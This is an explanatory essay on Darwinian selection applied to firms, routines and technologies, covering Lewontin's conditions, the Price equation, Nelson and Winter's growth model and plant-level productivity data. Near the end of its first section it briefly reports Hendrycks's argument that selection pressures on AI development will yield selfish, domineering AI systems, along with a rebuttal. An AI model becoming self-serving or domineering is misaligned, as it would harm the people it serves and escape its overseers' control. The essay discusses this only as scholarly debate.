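# Evolutionary accounts of firms, routines and technologies, and what they suggest about populations of AI models

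## What does a population need in order to evolve by selection?

Evolutionary accounts of economic and technical change take the pattern Charles Darwin found in living things and apply it to firms, products and techniques. The members of a population differ, new members resemble the ones they come from, and some leave more successors than others, so the make-up of the population changes over time. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues point out in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (2008) that Darwin himself applied selection to the elements of language and to tribal groups, and that Walter Bagehot, Thorstein Veblen and others soon extended it to customs, nations and business firms. The modern version in economics goes back mainly to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

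People also use "evolve" for any gradual change, which causes confusion. A chain of shops can change completely without selection if the owner refits every shop. To tell that kind of change from selection, we need to state what selection requires.

### Three conditions

The short statement that biologists and philosophers cite most often is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, given here in their later and better wording.

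The population needs variation among its members. Foxes in one valley differ in leg length, and kettles in one shop differ in size, price and shape.

Evolution by selection requires heredity, which means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members of the population. Long-legged foxes tend to have long-legged cubs. A manufacturer's new kettle usually keeps the heating element and handle of the model it replaces, so it resembles that model more than it resembles a rival's kettle.

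Selection also requires differential reproduction, meaning that the differences between members affect how many offspring they leave. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population, although neither strain takes anything from the other. In the shop, the maker orders another run of the kettle that sells and drops the one that does not.

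Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be genetic or cultural. He also described selection among molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw materials, and copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings.

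The 1970 wording was too strict in requiring reproductive success itself to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows that it is enough for a trait that affects success to be heritable. Suppose that height is heritable and that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on.

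A population can also meet all three conditions without changing. The philosopher Robert Brandon imagined a population in which wealth runs in families and the rich have more children, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. Godfrey-Smith's numerical version has twelve people in three wealth classes. The heritability of wealth (the slope of the line that best predicts children's wealth from their parents') is 0.74, and the richest have the most children, yet the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last. Selection raises average wealth by the same amount that the children's tendency to be poorer than their parents lowers it.

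Godfrey-Smith also excludes two kinds of change that look like selection. One is luck, as when tall individuals happen to have more offspring, but not because of their height, and height drifts upwards. The other is pure culling, in which some members die and none reproduce. A recession that bankrupts the least productive firms raises average productivity, but on this view it is at most part of a selection process until the survivors leave copies of some kind. He defines evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction.

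### Replicators and interactors

None of this settles which things reproduce. A fox lives or starves as a whole animal, but its genes are what last over many generations. Richard Dawkins used the word replicator for things that last by making copies of themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he gave replicators two roles, producing copies and influencing their own survival through the bodies they help to build. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull proposed a separate word, interactor, for whatever plays the second role. An interactor, such as the fox, meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure there makes some replicators spread more than others.

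Aldrich and colleagues count something as a replicator only if the original helps to cause the copy, the two are substantially similar, and information about how to cope with some problem passes from one to the other. Laughter spreading through a room doesn't qualify, because it only triggers what each hearer could already do. In the economy, three of the six co-authors take firms to be interactors and habits and organisational routines to be replicators, while others, including Hull, prefer people or groups as the interactors and ideas as the replicators. Either way, the distinction is useful because one can survive without the other. For example, a company can fail while competitors that copied its way of scheduling deliveries continue to use it.

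Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not generally require replicators. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than randomly chosen members of the population. This is a much weaker requirement than faithful copying, and sexual reproduction does not copy either parent whole. He seems right that a population without clear replicators can still evolve, though the pair of terms helps describe many cases.

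### Splitting a change into two parts

Brandon's example has two forces in it, and the three conditions give no way of weighing one against the other. An equation that George Price published in 1970 does. It divides the change in a population's average into a part that comes from some members multiplying or growing more than others, and a part that comes from members or their offspring being different from what they were:

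$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}_w(\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the trait, such as height or productivity, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, $w$, is a member's reproduction or growth divided by the population's average. The selection effect, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, is positive when members with a high value of the trait also tend to multiply more than average, and zero when the two have no linear relationship. The other term, the transmission effect, is the average change in the trait from each member to its offspring (or to its own later self), with more weight on the members that multiplied more.

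Take two firms that each hold half of a market.

| | Share before | Share after | Relative fitness | Productivity before | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 10 | 14 |
| Firm B | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 20 | 20 |

Average productivity, weighted by market share, rises by 2.6, from 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 to 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 20 = 17.6. If only the shares had changed, the average would have reached 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16, so the selection effect is 1.0. The covariance formula gives the same figure, since the mean of $wz$ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 20 = 16 and the product of the means of $w$ and $z$ is 1 × 15 = 15. The transmission effect is Firm A's improvement of 4 weighted by its new share, or 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. In this market, Firm A's improvement therefore contributed more to the rise than the shift in market share towards the more productive firm.

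The total can also be split another way. Counting Firm A's improvement at its old share gives 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 instead of 1.6, which leaves 0.6 for selection instead of 1.0. The two splits differ by 0.4 because Firm A improved while losing share, and they count the effect of that overlap in different terms. The figures 1.6 and 1.0 come from the more usual form. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the version with 2.0 because it keeps differences in fitness out of the transmission term. Godfrey-Smith replies that it does so only by letting inheritance into the selection term, and he thinks neither version is superior in principle. Two estimates of how much selection there is in an industry are comparable only if both divide the total in the same way.

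The equation also doesn't identify causes. If Firm A lost its ten points of market share because of a fire in its warehouse, the covariance is still 1.0. It measures how much growth and productivity varied together, so finding out whether productivity caused the growth requires other evidence.

### Five tests

From the conditions and the equation come five questions that one can put to any population, of foxes or of firms.

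1. Is there variation? Members have to differ in ways that could matter to their success, and new differences have to keep appearing, since selection often uses them up. Computer viruses are a good example of the lack. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, a discussion of natural selection and AI, count most of them as marginal cases because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation.

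2. Do offspring inherit the differences, and how accurately? DNA copying makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair bring the rate in cells like ours down to roughly one in ten billion per generation. If copying is too poor, each generation scrambles what selection gained in the one before. It also matters where traits come from. When they pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring, which biologists call horizontal transfer, the family tree becomes a tangle.

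3. Do members reproduce, or do they only grow and persist? This is harder to answer than it sounds, even in biology. What looks like a forest of quaking aspens may be hundreds of trunks on a single root system, and a strawberry plant sends out runners that become separate plants. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, is permissive here: if the strawberry's new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce and pass on their quirks, the ingredients of selection are present. A firm that opens a second branch is in much the same position as the strawberry. Nor does a parent have to supply any of the material. An infected cell builds the new particles of a retrovirus such as HIV, just as a factory builds the next copy of a design. The doubtful cases lie where a "parent" only reshapes something that already exists, as a prion (a misfolded protein)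 does when it makes a neighbouring protein misfold too.

4. How much of the change is selection, and how much is alteration of the members? The Price equation gives the form of the answer, and the numbers have to come from data. Some economists hold that the spread of novelties matters more than selection in the economy. Aldrich and colleagues treat that as a claim that the transmission effect is the larger of the two, which may well be true and does not count against the framework.

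5. How far does purpose steer the variation? Mutations do not lean towards what an animal needs, whereas engineers make changes that they expect to work. Selection can operate on directed variation too, but it may then have less left to explain, because much of the improvement was already there in what the engineers put forward. Purpose can enter at the choosing stage as well. Boudry and Friederich think that its effect there is the greater one, and they give the example of dogs, which breeders have selected for meekness and obedience.

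Few populations clearly meet or clearly fail every one of these conditions, so Godfrey-Smith places populations in a space with several dimensions. These include how faithful heredity is, how much variation there is, how strongly members compete, and how far success depends on a member's own character rather than on accidents such as lightning. Another is smoothness, which is high when a small change in a trait brings a small change in success. Populations that score high on enough of these dimensions are his paradigm cases, which can build new and useful structures. Others qualify only minimally or at the margin. For example, the cells in an animal's body vary and divide, but which of them leave descendants in the next animal depends mostly on their position and hardly at all on their own character.

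These dimensions are difficult to measure. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, imagines two populations with the same average smoothness. In one, the relation between trait and success is moderately smooth everywhere, while in the other it is flat over half the range and jagged over the rest. The two would evolve quite differently, but a single score would not distinguish them. Godfrey-Smith replies that high, intermediate and low may be the finest scale possible, and that the space is a tool for thinking. It would be unwise to expect a finer scale for firms or software, where even counting the offspring takes some argument.

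The degree to which a population meets Lewontin's conditions matters because meeting them predicts little by itself. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the development of AI systems meets the conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish and domineering systems. Boudry and Friederich agree that it meets the conditions but reject his conclusion, since breeding lapdogs also meets them and produces docile animals.

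### Four populations

Four populations of made things are worth putting to these tests. Economists have studied firms the longest, and records of firms' size, productivity and survival allow a split like the one worked out above. Technologies, from aircraft to computers, form lines of successive designs, and new designs often combine parts of several older ones. Anyone may copy and alter the source code of open-source software, so a group of developers can copy a whole project and continue it separately. AI models are the youngest of the four populations.

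A current AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a fixed scheme of calculation and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want, and from then on the weights determine how it behaves. Computers can copy the files that hold the weights almost without error. Fine-tuning produces a child model by training an existing model further, often on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It starts from the parent's weights, whereas training from scratch starts from random numbers. Nearly all the difference between parent and child therefore comes from training that somebody chose to do, not from copying errors. Fine-tuning adds a member to the population if the developer keeps the parent's files, but only alters an existing member if the developer overwrites them.

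## What do firms pass on, according to Nelson and Winter?

The economist Armen Alchian revived the idea of selection among firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which dropped the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian pointed out that a manager who faces an uncertain future cannot maximise profit even in principle, because each action has several possible outcomes and the ranges of outcomes overlap. If one project has a higher average return than another but also a wider spread, no calculation shows which will actually earn more. Alchian thought economists could manage without the calculation, because firms that earn positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

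He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving after a while, although none of them planned anything. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he will not adjust his workforce. Firms that already use little labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway. In the Price equation, this is a selection effect with no transmission effect.

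Luck can matter a great deal to which firms survive in such a world. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can rule this out without knowing how many firms started.

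Alchian then added purposeful behaviour to his account. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up on costs, and an imperfect copy sometimes works better than the original. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, so economists may as well assume that firms maximise profit.

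In a 1952 article, Edith Penrose, who later became known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biological analogies to explain firms. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if the two cases have enough in common, and that biological analogies leave out firms' motives, above all the search for profit. She also thought that they made the growth of big business look natural and inevitable, and she called it "downright obscurantism" to treat that growth as the unfolding of a firm's genetic nature.

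Penrose had more technical objections too, which Tokumaru sets out in *Innovation and Organization*. She argued that firms try to change the environment that is supposed to select them, so an economist cannot predict what survival will require. She also thought random behaviour was inconsistent with selection. Tokumaru takes this to mean that the argument needs some kind of genetic mechanism, because selection takes time and a firm has to stay much the same while it happens. Alchian's travellers, for example, each pick a road at random but then keep to it. If they picked again every morning, the petrol stations would have nothing lasting to select.

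Sidney Winter took up this gap in his doctoral thesis. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls testing Friedman's claim with simple models of an industry and finding that whether it held depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. He distinguished the rule a firm follows from the action the rule produces on a given day. Selection works on the results of actions, but the rules last longer than any one action.

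Suppose one firm calculates its best output every month and another makes 100 units every month out of habit. If 100 units happens to be the best output at the going price, both firms break even, and neither grows or shrinks. Winter called this state, in which no surviving firm makes a profit or a loss, a selection equilibrium. A firm with a poor rule can survive in this state indefinitely, and the two firms behave differently only when the price changes.

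### What a routine is

Winter and Richard Nelson were colleagues in 1967 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the book that grew out of their work, made such lasting rules its central subject and called them routines. A routine is a regular, repeatable way an organisation does something. A bakery has routines for making dough, setting prices and hiring staff. It also has routines for deciding when to buy another oven and for looking for better recipes when sales are poor.

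Nelson and Winter explain why routines last by treating them as the organisation's equivalent of individual skills. Their main example of a skill, according to AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, is driving a car. A good driver drives smoothly without being able to say fully how, and a learner cannot get the skill from a book alone. Such knowledge is called tacit. The bakery may have a manual, but much of its knowledge lies in how each worker responds to the others, and it keeps that knowledge by using it, which Nelson and Winter call remembering by doing.

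Routines also last because they limit conflict within the firm. Managers and workers have partly conflicting interests, and over time they settle into unwritten terms about how hard people work, how closely they are supervised, and who decides what. Nelson and Winter call a routine in this sense a truce. People avoid even harmless changes because these may look like attempts to renegotiate the terms. A firm can therefore go on using a routine after everyone in it knows of a better one.

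Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes for three reasons. Routines are lasting features of a firm that shape what it does, although circumstances matter as well. A plant that the firm builds tomorrow will have many of the routines of today's plants. And firms with some routines do better than firms with others, so those routines come to account for more of the industry. In the book, firms change their routines by looking for better ones, not by accident, and the search is itself partly routine. This partly answers Penrose's objection, since it gives purpose a place in the theory. Levallois reports that late in life Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and told Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist in the field, that she had revised her opinion.

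### The growth model

Nelson and Winter used routines to explain how whole economies grow, in a computer simulation first published in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (Nelson, Winter and Schuette, 1976). They compared it with Robert Solow's 1957 study of the American economy outside farming from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. Solow assumed an aggregate production function, a formula that gives total output from total capital and labour, and that firms pay each input what it adds to output. Under these assumptions, extra capital explained only about an eighth of the rise. He attributed the remaining seven eighths to technical change, a term that covered every other cause.

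Winter complains that most of the growth theory that followed Solow studied the properties of steady growth and left technical change itself unexplained. In the simulation, technical change comes from individual firms that look for better methods. Every firm makes the same product, which sells at a price of 1. A firm has a stock of capital, $K$, and a technique. The technique consists of two numbers, the capital and the labour needed for one unit of output, $a_k$ and $a_l$. Firms always run at full capacity, so output is $K/a_k$. If the wage is $w$, the gross return on a unit of capital is

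$$r = \frac{1 - w\,a_l}{a_k}$$

Each year of the simulation then goes as follows.

1. The firms' total demand for labour, set against the supply of labour, determines the wage.

2. A firm whose return is at least 16% keeps its technique and does not look for another. This is satisficing, or settling for good enough.

3. A firm below 16% searches. It may search locally, among possible techniques in a fixed stock, where techniques close to its current one are the likeliest to turn up. Or it may look at what other firms do, in which case it is most likely to find the techniques that account for the most output.

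4. The firm adopts what it finds only if the new technique would give a higher return at the current wage.

5. Some capital wears out. The firm pays a required dividend and invests the rest of its gross profit in new capital, which uses its current technique.

6. Outsiders with a technique that would return more than 16% may enter the industry with some capital of their own.

An invented example shows how these rules produce growth. At a wage of 0.5, a firm that needs 2 units of capital and 1.4 hours of labour for each unit of output earns (1 − 0.7)/2, or 15%, so it searches. It finds a technique that needs 2.1 units of capital and 1.2 hours of labour and would earn (1 − 0.6)/2.1, or about 19%, so it adopts the technique and stops searching. The firm now has more profit to invest, and as it and other firms expand, they bid up the wage. At a wage of 0.6, the new technique earns only about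 13%, compared with 8% for the old one, and the firm starts searching again. A higher wage reduces returns most for techniques that use a lot of labour, so techniques that save labour pass the test more and more often. Capital per hour of work therefore rises, although no firm has compared all the available techniques.

The transmission effect includes firms adopting better techniques, and the selection effect includes firms with better techniques growing faster. The 16% rule links the two effects, because firms with good techniques mostly grow while firms with poor ones mostly change technique.

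Nelson and Winter started the simulated economy near the American values for 1909 and ran it in sixteen versions. The versions covered every combination of four settings, each at two levels: how local the search was, how much firms relied on imitation, how large a dividend they had to pay, and whether search leaned towards saving labour. Output per hour, capital per hour and wages rose at rates in the range of Solow's figures. No run reproduced American history year by year, which is to be expected because the model did not include the Depression or the world wars.

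Nelson and Winter then fitted aggregate production functions to the simulated totals, as Solow had done with the real ones. In many runs the fit was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The simulated economy contains no such function and no firm that maximises over a full set of techniques. A production function that fits American data closely is therefore poor evidence that American firms maximise.

The same reasoning limits what the simulation can establish. Winter objects that results which fit both the standard theory and its rivals still count as successes for the standard theory, and a few slow upward trends fit both. Nelson and Winter had also chosen the model's constants with the American figures in mind. They showed that satisficing, local search and imitation are enough to produce growth of the observed kind. That is a worthwhile result, but it does not show that American growth came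 about in this way.

The simulation also did not test what the book says about skills and truces. Within a run, every firm follows the same rules for search and investment, and only techniques and capital differ. Each technique is two numbers that an imitator can copy without loss, which is a strong assumption for anything tacit. Only evidence from times when conditions change could distinguish the theories. Nelson argues in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (1995) that knowing that firms behave "as if" they maximise is only a start on predicting what they will do at such times. Pavitt, an innovation specialist at the University of Sussex, judged that later work building on the book had made mixed progress. He saw the most progress where people brought in empirical evidence, often from outside evolutionary economics, and the least where the discussion stayed theoretical.

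### Does a growing firm reproduce?

When a simulated firm invests, it produces more with its technique, but no new firm appears. The same is true of the bakery if it doubles the size of its only building. If it opens a second bakery across town, there is still one firm, but two sets of bakers now have a dough-making routine. So growth does not reproduce firms, but it sometimes reproduces routines.

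The Price equation applies whether or not the members of a population reproduce, but Lewontin's conditions require parents and offspring. In a population of firms that only grow or shrink, the persistence of each firm's routines plays the role that heredity plays among foxes. Growth and shrinkage can then sort the existing routines, but only until the best one has taken the market. Any further change has to come from search, imitation or new firms.

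Some new firms do have something like parents. Steven Klepper traced the founders of American car makers and found that companies started by former employees of the leading producers tended to last longer than other newcomers, and that many of them set up around Detroit. The founders may have taken good routines with them. But the leading firms may instead have hired the most capable people, who would have done well anywhere, so survival alone doesn't show that routines were passed on.

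Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, many of them founded by lawyers from older firms. He found that when people and routines moved from a parent firm to its offspring, the new firm became more likely to survive and the parent less likely. Genetic copying leaves the original in place, but when a partner leaves with her clients and her way of handling a case, the old firm may lose what the new one gains. Unlike an animal, a firm can have more than two parents, because its founders may come from several firms. Routines can also spread without a new firm being founded, when an employee carries one from one established company to another. This is called horizontal transfer.

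Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, clarify much of this by treating habits and routines as the replicators and the firm as the interactor. On this view, a firm does not need offspring. A bakery that prospers and opens branches spreads its routines, which may be lost if it closes.

To count as replicators, habits have to meet much the same three criteria that Aldrich and colleagues use, and a fourth that Hodgson and Knudsen take from the anthropologist Robert Aunger, which is that one thing has to become two. For them, a habit is an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in certain situations, and it may go unused for long periods. A disposition cannot be copied directly, so an apprentice watches the baker, imitates her, and with repetition acquires a habit of her own. The two habits produce similar behaviour, though what goes on in the two brains may be quite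 different. Any changes the baker has made to her behaviour can also pass to the apprentice, which Hodgson and Knudsen call a "Lamarckian" possibility.

Their argument covers habits well but the routines of whole organisations less securely, because a routine needs several people with different parts to play, and copying it means getting all those parts to fit together again elsewhere. The fourth criterion also fails for the departing partner if her old firm can no longer do what she did.

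The word "routine" is also ambiguous. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in 2003 that every routine has an ostensive aspect, the abstract pattern people have in mind when they speak of "how we hire", and a performative aspect, the particular performances by particular people. A company's hiring routine might be to attract applicants, screen them and choose one, but no two rounds of hiring are the same. One manager skips the second interview because a good candidate has another offer. If that works, others do it too, and after a while skipping it becomes the company's usual practice.

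This resembles Winter's division between a rule and the actions it produces, except that in Winter's models the actions do not change the rule, whereas in Feldman and Pentland's account the performances also maintain and alter it. Genes are closer to Winter's rules, since an animal's behaviour does not rewrite its DNA. Comparing routines to genes requires a routine to be the abstract pattern, which can pass from one place to another, rather than the performances, which are never repeated exactly. Because the pattern changes with use, the comparison holds only as long as those changes are slow compared with the growth and failure of firms. That may well be so for a mark-up rule, but it may not be for the way a young company develops products.

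The economist Nicolai Foss doubts that an evolutionary theory of the firm needs routines. Foss (2006), in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, complains that after more than twenty years nobody had clearly defined them, and suspects that evolutionary economists keep the word because they feel they need a counterpart to genes. In his view, the theory only needs firms to adjust slowly. Firms grow at different rates and do not quickly become alike, for many possible reasons, including political deadlock among a firm's factions and its managers' biases.

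Foss is right about one part of the theory, since any lasting difference between firms is enough for a selection effect, and the simulation needs only slow changes of technique. But deadlock and bias explain why a firm stays as it is, not why a way of working turns up in a second plant, a rival or a company founded by former employees. For that, something has to pass between them. How much passes, and how accurately, is an empirical question.

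Evidence about routines is hard to get. Peter Klein, who writes on the same site, suggested in reply to Foss that one could test how much a brand matters by replacing the whole workforce and keeping the name. This test does not work for routines, because they exist partly in the people, and replacing everyone would remove both at once. Brayden King, a sociologist of organisations, answered with McDonald's, where staff turn over quickly and the food stays the same, down to the amount of ketchup on the bun. His example is persuasive for simple, tightly specified work, but less so for work that depends on tacit skill, since in most firms the staff change a few at a time and newcomers learn from those still there. A cleaner test would be to open a second site with entirely new people and see how much of the first site's performance appears there.

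## Do markets select the better firms?

Selection can spread good routines only if the firms that have them grow faster than the rest. Economists often write this assumption as a replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of one type of organism through a population. The British economist Stanley Metcalfe made it central to his account of competition. Its simplest form is

$$\Delta s_i = A\, s_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

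Here $s_i$ is the market share of firm $i$, $\pi_i$ is its productivity, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the industry's average productivity, weighted by market share. The positive number $A$ measures how strongly growth responds to differences in productivity. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) uses a looser version that requires only that a bigger advantage brings faster growth. The usual reason given for why more productive firms grow faster is that they can charge less, or earn more and invest the profit.

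In the earlier example, two firms each hold half of a market, with productivities of 10 and 20. If $A$ is 0.04, Firm B's share rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 0.10 in a year, from 50% to 60%. If neither firm changes its methods, B has 90% of the market after five years and 99% after ten. Its gains slow because the market's average productivity gets closer to B's own as its share grows.

Multiplying each firm's change in share by its productivity and adding up the results gives the rise in the industry's average:

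$$\Delta \bar{\pi} = \sum_i \pi_i\,\Delta s_i = A \sum_i s_i\,\pi_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) = A\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$$

This is the selection effect in the Price equation when growth depends on productivity alone. In the example it is 0.04 × 25 = 1.0 in the first year and 0.04 × 24 = 0.96 in the second. Selection raises average productivity faster when firms differ more, but it also reduces those differences as weaker firms shrink. So the equation predicts that in real industries, more productive firms will gain market share and productivity gaps will close unless new ones keep opening.

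### Growth within plants and between them

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, tested how much shifts in share contribute to growth, using the US Census of Manufactures. The census records the output, employment, equipment and materials of individual plants. They divided each industry's productivity growth between 1977 and 1987 into five parts:

$$\Delta P = \sum_{C} s\,\Delta p + \sum_{C} (p - P)\,\Delta s + \sum_{C} \Delta p\,\Delta s + \sum_{N} s'(p' - P) - \sum_{X} s\,(p - P)$$

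A plant has productivity $p$ and share $s$ at the start of the decade, and $p'$ and $s'$ at the end. $P$ is the industry's average productivity at the start. The plants in $C$ stayed open throughout, those in $N$ opened during the decade, and those in $X$ closed.

The first part, growth within plants, is the growth that would have occurred if no plant's share had changed. The between part is positive when share moves towards plants that were already above average. The cross part is positive when the plants that improve also grow. The last two parts add up to net entry, which is positive when new plants are better than the old average and closing plants are worse.

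In the two-firm example, the within part is 2.0, the between part 1.0 and the cross part −0.4. The between part is the selection effect, and the other two add up to the transmission effect of 1.6.

Foster and colleagues also tried a second method, which weights each plant by the average of its opening and closing shares and so has no cross part. They measured productivity both as output per hour and as multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, equipment and materials. Over the decade, multifactor productivity rose by about 10% in the average industry and output per hour by about 21%. The table gives the percentage of that growth they assign to each part.

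| Measure | Weights | Within plants | Between plants | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity | Opening shares | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Multifactor productivity | Average shares | 65 | 10 | none | 25 |
| Output per hour | Opening shares | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Output per hour | Average shares | 70 | 0 | none | 30 |

Improvement inside plants that stayed open accounts for about half to three quarters of the growth. Shifts of share towards plants that were already good account for very little, and on one measure they slightly reduced growth.

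The cross part is harder to interpret, because errors in the records can produce it. If a plant overstates its output, it looks both more productive and larger, which makes the cross part positive. Overstated hours make a plant look larger but less productive, which makes the cross part negative. The second method is less sensitive to such errors. But some of the cross part is real. American steel mills shrank while they retooled, and the average steelworker's plant went from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985. Steel's output per hour rose by about 30% over the decade, and the cross part was −23% of that rise, because the plants that improved were shedding workers.

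The length of the period also matters. Suppose a plant found a better method in 1979 and grew because of it until 1987. A comparison of 1977 with 1987 puts that growth in the cross part, because the plant's productivity in 1977 was ordinary. Yearly figures would count much of the same growth as selection, because the plant already had the better method when most of those years began.

Much of net entry's contribution to productivity growth isn't selection, although it looks like the clearest case. Plants that closed had produced 22% of output in 1977, and their multifactor productivity was only about 4% below that of the survivors. Moving their output to the survivors would have raised the industry's average by about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the decade's growth. The gap in output per hour was 17%, and the same calculation gives about a fifth of the decade's growth. The rest of net entry's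 contribution comes from new plants, which in 1987 were about as productive as established plants on the multifactor measure and somewhat less productive per hour. The new plants brought in modern methods, but established plants had modernised too.

Selection is easier to see among new plants. Foster and colleagues followed plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would close within ten years produced about 17% less per hour than established plants in the same industry, while those that would survive produced about 6% less. By 1987 the survivors had narrowed the gap to under 2%. Both selection and learning were at work in this group, since the less productive newcomers tended to close and the others improved.

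Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all of the growth in American retailers' labour productivity in the 1990s came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and many of those that closed were their owners' only shops. Car repair in the United States followed the same pattern.

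### Do productive firms grow faster?

The between part is a total for a whole industry, so it only indirectly shows how closely a firm's growth follows its productivity. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied this link directly in *Corporate performances and market selection*, using manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy (1991–2004) and France (1989–2004). More productive firms earned higher profits, and the difference lasted for years, but neither more productive nor more profitable firms grew much faster. Relative productivity accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variance in growth rates.

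This estimate may have been too low because the method compares each firm only with itself in other years. A firm that is always twice as productive as its rivals and always grows faster adds nothing to such an estimate. Dosi and colleagues therefore used a method that also counts a firm's average productivity over the whole period. They studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007.

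The link was still weak in all four countries. A firm's growth depended more on whether it had recently become more productive than on how productive it was, which fits the large positive cross part in the American plant data. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. The American firms were all publicly listed, and the records did not show whether a firm that dropped out of the database had closed. The result therefore describes competition among firms still in business and does not rule out strong selection through closure.

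Profit led to growth in Nelson and Winter's simulation, but the owner of a productive real firm may take the money out or may not want to run a larger business. Dosi and colleagues report that Bottazzi and colleagues attribute much of the unexplained variation to such freedom of strategy, and some of it to researchers' ignorance. Friedman's argument for assuming profit maximisation would need a much tighter link than the one in these data.

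### Efficient firms and profitable firms

One problem is that most censuses record the value of a firm's sales, not how much it produces. Suppose two bakeries bake the same number of loaves per hour, but one is beside a railway station and can charge 20% more. In the records, that bakery looks 20% more productive.

In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated efficiency from demand by studying American plants that make simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete, for which the census records both quantities and prices. Plants that made more with the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, whereas plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, but because efficiency lowers prices and strong demand raises them, earlier studies based on revenue had understated both effects.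 New plants also charged less than established ones, so those studies had understated new plants' efficiency.

*The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the retail study, models shops that differ in efficiency and local demand. The average shop has about 14 employees, five of whom have to be there even if nobody comes in. In this model, profit has a correlation of 0.9 with sales per worker but only 0.7 with the real quantity sold per worker. These figures depend on the model's constants, but they show why sales per worker may predict closure better than efficiency does.

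So the trait that helps firms survive is profitability, which depends on efficiency but also on location, reputation and luck with customers. This matters for the evolutionary argument because some sources of profit, such as the station bakery's location, cannot be passed on to rivals the way a recipe can.

### Why large gaps persist

The equation's second prediction, that gaps between firms close, fits the evidence poorly. Dosi and colleagues found that in British manufacturing a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. An American shop a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking sells about 77% more per worker than one a quarter of the way from the bottom. Plants that rank high at one census also tend to rank high at the next.

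Foster and colleagues list several reasons from earlier research for the gaps between firms. Firms cannot know in advance which products and methods will work, so they try different ones and get different results. Some managers are better than others. Wages and energy cost more in some places. Knowledge of new methods takes years to reach competitors, and a plant may keep the same machines from one decade into the next. Most of these reasons either open new gaps or slow the closing of old ones, so selection may never eliminate the gaps.

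Productivity gains are also partly temporary. Plants that improve unusually fast in one period tend to improve more slowly afterwards. After one very good year, a manager therefore has reason to wait before hiring or building another plant, which weakens the link between productivity and growth even if everyone behaves sensibly.

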